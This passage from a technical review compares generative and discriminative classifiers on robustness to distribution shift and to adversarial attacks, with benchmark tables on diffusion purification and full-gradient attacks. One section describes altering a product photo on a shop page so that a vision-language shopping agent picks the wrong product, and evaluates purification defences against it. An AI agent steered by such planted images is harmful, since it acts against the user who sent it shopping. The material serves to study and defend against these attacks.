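| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on shifted data every time, but the size of its lead varied widely, and so did the accuracy it lost on ordinary data. On Waterbirds it more than doubled worst-group accuracy, and on Camelyon17 it made less than half as many errors on the new hospital's slides. On CelebA it beat a network trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond portraits by only half a point, and was 2.9 points less accurate on ordinary portraits. On CivilComments it lost more than ten points of accuracy on ordinary comments.

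Effective robustness gives a different ranking. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lie on the same trend line as the discriminative ones, so their better results on shifted data are about what their results on ordinary data would predict. They lie above the line on CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon17, where the results are noisy. Li and colleagues also found effective robustness on two sets of ordinary photographs whose test images show different subtypes of the training categories.

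They trained every classifier from scratch so that extra data could not explain the results, but their diffusion models work on images compressed by a network pretrained on other images. When they replaced that network with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, while accuracy on the new hospital's slides in Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. Pretraining may therefore explain up to 18 points of the 47-point lead on Waterbirds, but none of the lead on Camelyon17.

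Training from scratch also puts discriminative networks at a disadvantage, because in practice they usually start from pretrained weights. In a preliminary test on CelebA, a ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs did better than one trained from scratch, but still fell well short of the generative classifier's trend. The same test would be more informative on Waterbirds, where the generative classifier's lead is largest.

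### Testing the explanation

To find the cause of the advantage, Li and colleagues then measured gradients on CivilComments, treating toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. If discriminative training does run out of things to learn, its gradients should shrink. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples quickly vanished, and the gradient from minority examples started high and then decayed. In the generative model, both groups produced gradients of similar size, which grew slightly during training.

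This agrees with their explanation, but a large gradient does not show what a model is learning. The label is only a tiny part of what a generative model has to predict, so its gradients would stay large even if it learned only background details throughout training. The CelebA model's portraits are more direct evidence, though only an illustration. Li and colleagues generated portraits from the same starting noise at different stages of training, and the model began to produce blond men late in training. It had learned that men can be blond, despite having seen few examples.

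Model size is another possible cause, since the diffusion model has 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 26 million. But larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and on CivilComments the discriminative model in the main comparison was larger than the generative one, with 67 million parameters against 42 million. On Camelyon17, a small generative model did significantly better on the new hospital's slides than one 5.5 times its size.

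The most informative experiment kept the architecture fixed and changed where the label appeared. A language model learns p(x|y) if the label comes before the comment. If the label comes after, the model learns p(x) from the comment and p(y|x) from the label. Worst-group accuracy was 61.4% with the label first and 35.4% with it last, about the same as the 35.7% from training on p(y|x) alone. Learning to predict text therefore did not help unless the model also used those predictions to choose the label. Similarly, learning to denoise did not protect HybViT against adversarial attacks when it still chose labels discriminatively.

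### When a generative classifier takes the shortcut

Li and colleagues also studied an artificial task that shows when to expect a generative classifier to have an advantage. The label y is +1 or −1. A core feature equals y plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and a spurious feature equals y in 90% of examples and −y in the rest. The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which models each class as a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance.

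Without any other features, the result takes only a few lines to calculate. Because the two features vary independently within a class, LDA gives each one the weight

weight = (difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class).

For the core feature this is 2/σ². The spurious feature averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other, and its variance within a class is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or 4.44. Relative to the core feature, the spurious feature therefore has a weight of

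4.44 / (2/σ²) = 2.22 σ².

The relative weight is 0.05 at σ = 0.15 and 0.8 at σ = 0.6. In the minority group the spurious feature points to the wrong class, so LDA makes an error whenever noise pulls the core feature from its average of 1 to below the relative weight. This takes a drop of more than six standard deviations at σ = 0.15, but only a third of a standard deviation at σ = 0.6.

| | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.6 |
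|---|---|---|
| Relative weight of the spurious feature | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Error when the spurious feature is right | about 0 | 0.1% |
| Error when it is wrong (minority group) | about 0 | 37% |
| Average error | about 0 | 3.8% |
| Average error using the core feature alone | about 0 | 4.8% |

The last two rows show why a generative classifier uses the shortcut. Doing so lowers the average error, which Bayes' rule is meant to minimize on data like the training data. LDA gives the spurious feature too much weight because it fits a bell curve to something that takes only two values. But a generative classifier with exactly the right likelihoods would still give it a relative weight of 0.4 at σ = 0.6, and would misclassify 16% of the minority group. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) proves that Fisher's linear discriminant, which computes its weights the same way as LDA, always gives some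 weight in the misleading direction to a spurious feature that agrees with the label more often than not.

How much LDA relies on a feature depends on how consistently the feature predicts the label, not on the feature's size. Doubling the spurious feature halves its weight, so every prediction stays the same. When logistic regression, the discriminative method in the comparison, can fit all its training examples, it settles on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. A large feature provides a wide margin even with a small weight, so logistic regression is more prone than LDA to rely on a large shortcut feature.

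Li and colleagues ran simulations with 1,024 additional pure-noise features, which let a classifier memorise exceptions to the shortcut. At σ = 0.15, LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, and did about equally well on both groups. Logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. At σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

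They also varied the size of the spurious feature and the amount of noise. In some regions the generative method wins on both ordinary and shifted data, in others the discriminative method wins on both, and in a mixed region the discriminative method wins on ordinary data and the generative method on shifted data. They place CelebA and CivilComments in the mixed region, and Waterbirds and FMoW where the generative method always wins. They based these placements on the benchmark results, since nobody knows how to measure the size of a shortcut or its noise in real photographs, so the simulations help to explain those results but could not have predicted them.

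### The opposite result on text

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative vs Discriminative?* that comparing LDA with logistic regression is unfair. LDA has an exact solution that suits nearly Gaussian data, while logistic regression needs iterative fitting, which can give a poor solution when there are few examples. The paper therefore compares two small neural networks trained with the same gradient method and almost the same number of parameters, 17,410 in the discriminative network and 18,440 in the generative one. The generative network, MADE, predicts each feature in turn from the label and the features before it.

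Kasa and colleagues used a similar artificial task, again with a spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy, regardless of the amount of training data. As they added noise features, the accuracy of MADE, a generative model, fell almost to chance. In a comparison of two small transformers, the discriminative one again did better.

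This shows that a generative objective does not by itself protect against shortcuts, but some of the failure may be specific to MADE. MADE describes each feature with a single bell curve, although the spurious feature clusters around two values within each class. The same mismatch doubled LDA's reliance on the shortcut in the calculation above. The collapse with added noise also suggests that the model fits badly. Noise has the same distribution under both labels, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule if the model predicts it equally well under each.

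Kasa and colleagues then tested language models on film reviews. They had another model rewrite positive reviews mostly in Gen Z slang and negative ones mostly in Shakespearean English, so that style became a shortcut for sentiment. When 90% of the reviews followed this pattern, the worst-group accuracy of a generative classifier based on GPT-2 fell almost to zero, compared with about 27% for BERT, a standard discriminative model. Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in architecture and pretraining, so this result supports their controlled experiments but is weak evidence on its own.

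Kasa and colleagues also used CivilComments, and their results on it contradict those of Li and colleagues. The table shows overall and worst-group accuracy for models trained from scratch. The results from Kasa and colleagues are for their large models, which have about 120 million parameters.

| Model | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 91.4 / 35.7 | 91.9 / 42.2 |
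| Language model, label after the comment | 91.7 / 35.4 | 92.1 / 54.0 |
| Language model, label before the comment (generative) | 79.8 / 61.4 | 90.0 / 36.7 |

The two groups disagree about both kinds of language model. One likely reason is that their generative classifiers flag very different numbers of comments. The smallest generative model in Kasa and colleagues' tests scored 88.6% overall and 0% on the worst group. Its other published score is what a model would get by calling every comment harmless, which suggests that about 88.6% of the comments are harmless and that this model had learned nothing useful about toxicity. Li and colleagues' generative classifier scored 79.8%, lower than if it had flagged nothing, so it must have flagged many harmless comments. Flagging more comments raises accuracy on toxic comments about every group, whether or not a model relies on the shortcut. Lowering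 the discriminative model's threshold until it also scored 79.8% overall would show how much of the gain comes from flagging more comments.

The amount of data may also matter. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) re-examines, in modern text classifiers, the old pattern that generative classifiers do better than discriminative ones when data is scarce but level off at a higher error when data is plentiful. If that pattern holds, the large gains on Waterbirds, a small dataset, may not carry over to large datasets.

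### ImageNet without extra data

ImageNet allows a larger test, because many discriminative networks have been trained on exactly the same photographs. In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet as a classifier. At its higher resolution, its accuracy was 79.1% on ordinary photographs and 30.2% on ImageNet-A. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, scored 81.2% and 20.8%, and ResNet-101 scored 77.7% and 4.7%. The diffusion classifier's effective robustness on ImageNet-A was 15 to 25 points relative to the trend for discriminative networks, which no earlier method had achieved without extra data.

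The effect did not appear on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs similar to ImageNet's, or on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest why their model might do especially well on ImageNet-A. That dataset contains photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and a classifier that works very differently is less likely to make the same mistakes. Resolution also matters, since the diffusion classifier scored 20.0% at the lower of the two resolutions they tested, slightly below ViT-B/16.

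If the generative objective produces this robustness, other kinds of generative classifier should have it too. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, by Chen, Inouye and Gao, tested this on a hundred ImageNet classes. Their classifier is autoregressive. It converts an image into a series of discrete codes and predicts them in order from coarse to fine detail. The table compares it with a flow-based classifier, a diffusion classifier and several discriminative networks. ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects. The last column gives the computation per image in billions of operations.

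| Model | Ordinary | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 90.0 | 81.3 | 40.9 | 46.1 | 30.6 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9 | 83.9 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2 | 86.9 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 21.7 | 16.9 |
| Flow | 51.1 | 40.9 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
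| Diffusion | 90.3 | 80.6 | 38.3 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 16.2 | 415,056 |
| Autoregressive | 89.3 | 79.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 | 4,649 |

Each shifted test used only about 1,000 images, ten per class, to save computation. A score near 50% is therefore uncertain by about three points either way, and the diffusion classifier's score on sketches does not differ reliably from the two transformers' scores.

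ResNet-34 is a useful baseline because it is about as accurate on ordinary images as the diffusion and autoregressive classifiers. The autoregressive classifier beats ResNet-34 only on ImageNet-A and scores 12 points lower on sketches. The diffusion classifier clearly beats ResNet-34 on sketches and ImageNet-A, but not on the other three tests. ViT-B/16 does better on ImageNet-A than any of the generative classifiers, so high accuracy there does not require a generative model.

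### Denoising or generation

Because only the diffusion classifier did well on sketches, Chen, Inouye and Gao conclude that its robustness probably comes from learning to remove noise and not from the generative objective. Noise destroys fine texture before it destroys outlines, so a model that has to recognise very noisy images must learn to use outlines, which sketches preserve.

One of their additions supports this. They averaged the autoregressive classifier's likelihood over ten slightly noisy versions of each image's features. Before any fine-tuning, this raised accuracy on sketches from 36.0% to 40.4% and improved accuracy on the other four shifts. However, it also raised ordinary accuracy by five points.

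Training on noisy images is evidently not enough, because MeanFlow, another model that learns to turn noise into images, was a very poor classifier, with 50.3% accuracy on ordinary images and 3.9% on sketches. Some of the autoregressive model's failures could also come from how sensitive its codes are to noise. Adding a small amount of noise to an image's features left the image looking the same but changed 69% of its codes. A sketch differs from a photograph far more than that, so it might easily produce codes that the model has rarely seen.

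Better generation does not solve the problem either. Chen, Inouye and Gao found that generated images improved steadily from their smallest autoregressive model to their largest, but classification accuracy fell from 83.3% to 65.0%. The larger models were so good at predicting the next codes from the previous ones that they predicted them well even when given the wrong label. Fetaya and colleagues described this imbalance, in which the label contributes only a few bits out of thousands. By contrast, Li and colleagues saw the diffusion classifier's accuracy rise as its denoising loss fell during a single training run on CelebA.

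The computation in the last column is a serious obstacle, whatever the cause of the robustness. The diffusion classifier needs about 100,000 times as much computation as ResNet-50 because it runs a large network many times for each label. With Stable Diffusion and all thousand ImageNet classes, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds per image. The autoregressive classifier computes each likelihood in a single pass and rules out most labels using just the coarse version of the image, which takes a small part of the codes. It needs about a ninetieth of the diffusion classifier's computation, but still over 1,000 times as much as ResNet-50.

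### Shape, texture and pretraining

Jaini and colleagues used the text-to-image models Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti as classifiers. The first two are diffusion models, and Parti is autoregressive. The researchers classified each picture by comparing how well a model could predict it from descriptions of different classes, such as "A bad photo of a dog".

Jaini and colleagues first measured shape bias with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People score 96% on average, while most discriminative networks mainly classify by texture. They then measured accuracy on 17 sets of altered images, including silhouettes, sketches, blurred pictures and pictures with added noise.

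| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| CLIP, one description per class | 80% | 55% |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per class | 57% | 71% |
| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative network | 87% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% |

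The last three rows test the role of noise. Adding the kind of noise that diffusion models use raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 78% without generative training. Noise can therefore produce much of the effect, but noise cannot be the only cause, because Parti reached a shape bias of 92% without learning to denoise.

Shape bias is also a poor guide to robustness. The ResNet-50 with the strongest shape bias had the lowest accuracy on altered images. CLIP, which matches images to descriptions, became much more accurate but less shape-biased when given 80 descriptions per class. Parti followed shape almost as reliably as people, but was only two points more accurate on altered images than a plain ResNet-50. Of the three generative classifiers, only the two diffusion models came close to human accuracy, which fits what Chen, Inouye and Gao found on sketches.

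The accuracy of the diffusion models may depend heavily on their training data. Imagen was trained on 860 million captioned images, whereas the ResNet-50 in the table was trained only on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a discriminative network, but a version trained on an additional 940 million images scored 68% in the same benchmark, close to Stable Diffusion's 69%. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ in data, size, resolution and language encoder, so they do not attribute the results to a single factor.

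Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues compared two models that share a language encoder, which removes one of these differences. They used Winoground, a test of how well models understand combinations, which pairs two images with two captions made of the same words, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". A diffusion classifier based on Stable Diffusion matched both captions correctly in 38.5% of cases, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP, the discriminative model that provides Stable Diffusion's language encoder. Guessing gives 25%, and people reach 89.5%. The diffusion classifier scored 46.1% when the captions swapped only objects, but 29.2%, barely better than chance, when they swapped only relations, such as who is sitting and who is standing. A model without explicit parts can evidently learn a little about how a scene fits together.

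All three generative classifiers that Jaini and colleagues tested were also considerably worse than people at recognising rotated images, and their underlying models struggled to generate an upside-down dog when prompted. A generative classifier can rely only on how well its model explains an image, and these models had learned little about how objects look when rotated.

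## Using generative models to protect discriminative networks

A discriminative network can classify images with help from a diffusion model, which takes less compute than using the diffusion model as the classifier. The diffusion model can clean each image before the network classifies it, or generate extra training data for the network. None of these methods represents objects by parts, so their results are evidence only about the value of generative models.

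### Cleaning the image before classifying it

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, places a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier:

1. Add random noise to the image, enough to drown a small perturbation but not the object.
2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise gradually.
3. Give the cleaned image to the classifier.

Researchers call this purification. It is convenient because neither network needs retraining and the designer does not have to predict the attack.

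The added noise can hide a perturbation at each pixel without hiding its overall pattern. Suppose an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and the purifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 40. At any single pixel, the noise is typically much larger than the change. But the whole perturbation has an L2 size of 8 × √3072, or about 443, while the noise in that direction is typically about 40. The perturbation is therefore about eleven times as large as the noise along its direction, and some of its effect can survive the denoising. To find a perturbation that survives in a harmful form, an attacker needs accurate gradients through the whole purification process.

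Computing those gradients takes a lot of computation and memory, because denoising runs a large network many times and the usual method stores every step's intermediate results. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but gives only approximate gradients. They reported that DiffPure had 71.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. When Chen and colleagues, who designed the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), attacked DiffPure with exact gradients, its accuracy fell to 44.53%.

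Chen and colleagues blame the classifier for these errors, while Kassis and colleagues put more of the blame on the diffusion model. If Chen and colleagues are right, an attacker who wants a ship labelled "truck" only has to influence the few details of the purified image to which the classifier is oversensitive, without making the diffusion model draw a truck. Purification shrinks the perturbation but leaves the classifier just as sensitive to whatever remains.

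### Attacks with full gradients

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, describe a practical way to get exact gradients. While the purifier runs, the attack saves only the image and the random noise at each step. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and applying the chain rule:

gradient before a step = gradient after the step × derivative of the step.

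This roughly doubles the computing time, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. For one purifier with 1,500 steps, the standard method ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

They attacked three purifiers, each followed by the same ordinary classifier, on 510 CIFAR-10 images. Purifiers are random, so each gradient was an average over 20 runs (EOT). For the final test, they purified each attacked image 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. BPDA is the shortcut that ignores the purifier when computing gradients.

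| Purifier | No attack | BPDA | Full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3 | 86.1 | 41.8 |
| Diffusion model with discrete steps | 90.8 | 76.5 | 35.5 |
| Energy-based model | 84.5 | 49.8 | 6.1 |

DiffPure looks twice as robust as it is when evaluated with BPDA. RDC's headline accuracy was also measured with BPDA, but the error may be smaller because RDC changes its input much less than DiffPure does.

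The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 small noisy steps towards higher p(x). JEM adjusts its inputs in the same way but takes only 20 steps, and Grathwohl and colleagues expected more steps to make it more robust. The purifier's 6.1% is a reason to doubt that, though the purifier is a separate model that passes its output to an ordinary classifier.

An attack using full gradients, with perturbations limited to 4/255, reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 protected by DiffPure to 22% on 100 ImageNet photographs. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.9% for that combination.

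Averaging over many purifications helps with ordinary images but not with these attacks. Going from one run to 50 raised DiffPure's ordinary accuracy from 88.8% to 93.3%, but its accuracy under L-infinity attack fell from 43.5% to 41.8%. Averaging reinforces the answer most runs give, which is wrong for a successfully attacked image. Measuring accuracy with one run per image is also noisy, with results ranging from 48.3% to 58.3% across three repeated trials on 60 images.

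A purifier's performance also depends on how similar its training images are to the images it cleans. When Du and colleagues trained the discrete diffusion model on photographs of food and used it to clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under attack dropped from 35.5% to 7.7%. When they trained it on CINIC-10, which combines images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy was 37.9%.

All these figures are upper bounds. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes another purifier, notes that AutoAttack, a standard evaluation tool, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models. It also cites evidence that PGD with averaged gradients works better against them.

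### Compression with invented detail

Compressing an image discards fine detail, so it might discard an adversarial perturbation too. People have tried this defense with JPEG for about a decade, and attackers have defeated it by making JPEG differentiable. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) tested newer compression networks, some of which are partly generative. The partly generative ones fill in plausible texture for a tree's leaves where JPEG would leave a blur.

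Two of the networks, MRIC and CRDR, have a setting for how realistic the output should be, which allows a clean comparison. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet when each method first compresses and restores the image. Each result is for the most effective of several attacks, except for MRIC, which was tested only against PGD.

| Method | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 |
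|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0 | 21.1 | 6.4 |

Realistic output makes the classifier harder to attack. Räber and colleagues suggest that this is because such output stays close to the images the classifier was trained on, and because the invented detail obscures the perturbation. They report that gradient masking does not explain the effect, and randomness can't explain it either, since the networks are deterministic.

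Still, their attacks used only ten PGD steps by default, while careful tests often use a hundred or more. The protection is also partial at best, since 39.0% accuracy at 4/255 is more than 20 points below what adversarially trained networks now achieve.

### Images that AI agents read

Purification is most attractive where retraining is impractical, for instance to protect a large vision-language model that reads web pages and acts on them. Lin, Guo and colleagues tested this in November 2026 in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. Their agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick a requested product from a shop page with five photographs. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel value, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. The attacker also optimised the change to survive the compression and rescaling that websites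 apply.

The main purifier was a version of Divide-and-Conquer, a method that adds more noise to the regions that most activate the model and less elsewhere. It kept the agent's accuracy at 85.0% against an attacker who knew the agent's model but not the defence, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 3.0 points. Simple transformations such as JPEG compression kept accuracy under attack at 40.0% at most when they lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by no more than the purifier did. Stronger JPEG compression reached 68.3% under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 7.5 points.

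The results change when the attacker knows the defence. The table covers 60 pages and gives the worst result over a wider set of attacks, so the purifier starts from 87.5% here.

| Defence | Attacker does not know it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Purifier | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Purifier with more noise outside the marked regions | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |

The attack on the purifiers ran for only 60 steps, so the right-hand column may overstate their robustness. On a smaller set of 20 pages, running the attack for 180 steps and restarting it once lowered a simpler purifier's accuracy from 95% to 80%, but the main purifier lost only 2.5 points.

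Lin and colleagues also found that marking out regions for extra noise gave no measurable benefit, and that the protection came from the general noise level. Diffusion purifiers usually shrink the image to the size their network expects, which ruins small text. In their tests on questions about writing in photographs, shrinking lowered ordinary accuracy by 35.7 points, while cutting the image into overlapping tiles and purifying them at full size lowered it by 4.0.

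### Training on generated images

The other way to use a diffusion model is during training, after which the discriminative network works alone. Adversarial training suffers from a shortage of data, so the network's accuracy on attacked test images eventually starts to fall even while its training loss is still going down. A diffusion model trained on the same data can generate millions of new labelled images, because the user chooses each image's label in advance.

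Huang and colleagues compare several amounts of generated data on CIFAR-10 and add their own technique, which uses the diffusion model's internal features. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy without an attack, then under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Generated images | Standard recipe | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.6 / 55.3 | 89.2 / 57.7 |
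| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1 / 63.4 | 92.3 / 64.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4 / 67.3 | 93.2 / 67.9 |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 94.4 / 71.3 | 95.1 / 72.0 |

The rows differ in network and training length as well as data. Training length probably matters little, since doubling it with one million images raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Generated images therefore seem to account for most of the improvement. They also raise ordinary accuracy, which is unusual for a defence.

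The diffusion features serve as a target. For each training image, the frozen diffusion model processes a slightly noisy copy of the original, while the classifier processes an attacked copy. Training then minimises

adversarial training loss − 1.2 × similarity between the two sets of features,

after a small extra network has translated the classifier's features into the diffusion model's format. The classifier thus learns to describe an attacked image much as the diffusion model describes the unattacked one. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 and four million generated images, this raised a convolutional network from 74.4% to 76.3% without an attack and from 54.3% to 56.4% under attack.

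In one experiment, they replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images rather than denoise them. Robust accuracy in the one-million-image setting fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% of the standard recipe without a feature target. Exposure to noise is therefore not enough to improve robustness, and the generative training itself helps.

The features are not competitive without adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* reports that one classifier relying on them alone has 56% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 44% under APGD, an automatically tuned form of PGD. The 56% cannot be right, because AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than under APGD.

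### The best discriminative networks today

Generative classifiers have to compete with the best adversarially trained networks, which have improved since Chen and colleagues tested RDC against one with 70.90% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the results on RobustBench. The top CIFAR-10 entry is a very large convolutional network with 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The top ImageNet entry has 78.80% accuracy on ordinary images and 62.12% under attack at 4/255.

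RDC's 75.67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is no longer a meaningful lead. The gap is two images out of the 512 it was tested on, and RDC is almost four points less accurate without an attack. On ImageNet, the discriminative networks are ahead. RDC kept 58.40% accuracy under attack, but on a much easier version of the task, with nine broad categories instead of a thousand classes.

Adversarial training still lowers ordinary accuracy, a loss that papers on robustness rarely report explicitly. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 for L-infinity training and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The best ordinary networks of any design reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, about 6 and 12 points above even the top robust entries.

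### Where the two approaches meet

Adversarial training also gives a discriminative network some of the abilities of a generative model. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used one adversarially trained network to generate pictures, fill in missing regions and sharpen blurred images. To generate a dog, they started from a rough blur with the typical colours of dog photographs and ran PGD to raise the network's score for "dog". The result looks something like a dog, whereas the same procedure with an ordinary network produces meaningless patterns. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to small changes, so only large, dog-like changes raise its score much.

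*A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) gives a probabilistic account of this that treats adversarial training and sampling from a model as two aspects of the same procedure. JEM also combines discriminative and generative modeling, but starts from the generative side. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses JEM to study how closely a model matches human perception.

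A generative classifier can use adversarial training too. Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, trained ten small networks, one for each CIFAR-10 class. The network for class k learns to give a high score d_k(x) to images of its class and a low one to images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered those to raise the score. Yin treats d_k(x) as log p(x|k) up to an unknown constant, so with equally common classes Bayes' rule picks the label with the largest

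d_k(x) + c_k,

where the constants c_k are learned and turn out to be almost zero. The comparison is with a single adversarially trained discriminative network of about the same total size.

| Classifier | No attack | L2 up to 0.5 | Distance of generated images from real ones (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | 88.1 | 72.3 | 50.4 |
| Discriminative | 90.8 | 70.2 | 61.8 |

The generative classifier's lead grew with larger perturbations, although it had trained on smaller ones. But the two-point difference at 0.5 can fairly be read as a draw, because Yin used only PGD-type attacks and chose when to stop training by looking at the test set.

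It is also debatable how generative this classifier is. Without adversarial training, a network that learns to separate cats from other classes estimates how much more likely an image is among cats than among those classes, which is a discriminative quantity. Adversarial training is what pushes it towards modelling cats themselves, and it does the same for an ordinary network.

A robust network that can draw a dog does not necessarily sort images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made with it. The average had to be 50%, because each choice agrees with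 exactly one of the two networks, but one network could have scored well above the others, and none did, even though people largely agreed with each other. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time.

### Cost, unfamiliar attacks and ordinary accuracy

The next table compares the main options for CIFAR-10. The tests used different images and attacks, so gaps of a few points mean little. All the adversarially trained networks trained against L-infinity changes only, so the L2 attacks differ from those used in their training.

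| Method | No attack | L-infinity up to 8/255 | L2 up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no generated images | 84.6 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| Adversarial training, generated images and diffusion features | 95.1 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
| Top of RobustBench for L-infinity | 93.6 | 75.3 | – |
| DiffPure, full-gradient attack | 93.3 | 41.8 | 77.7 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 |
| RDC | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

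DiffPure and the plain diffusion classifier have almost the same pattern of results, so it seems to make little difference to robustness here whether the diffusion model cleans the image for an ordinary network or classifies the image itself. Both do well when the total change to the image is small and badly when it is large, as under the L-infinity limit of 8/255, which allows more than three times the L2 change in the last column.

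Adversarial training with generated images is the best choice against an attack that the designer anticipated. The training requires a lot of computation, with up to 50 million generated images and 2,000 passes, but classifying an image afterward takes a single run of the network. A network trained for one kind of change may fail on another, as happened with StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels.

Purification needs no such training and loses less ordinary accuracy. On the images that Du and colleagues used, DiffPure with 50 purifications scored less than two points below the unprotected classifier's 95.1%. But those 50 purifications multiply the computation needed for every classification. Using fewer denoising steps can make each purification much faster. For the shopping agent, Lin and colleagues cut the time to purify a page from 45.6 seconds to about one by running the diffusion network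 four times instead of 200, with no clear loss of robustness.

If the classifier behind the purifier is the weak point, the obvious remedy is to use an adversarially trained one. Räber and colleagues note that purification should work independently of the classifier's own robustness. But their tests and the full-gradient attacks on DiffPure both used ordinary classifiers, so these results do not show how much combining purification with adversarial training would help.
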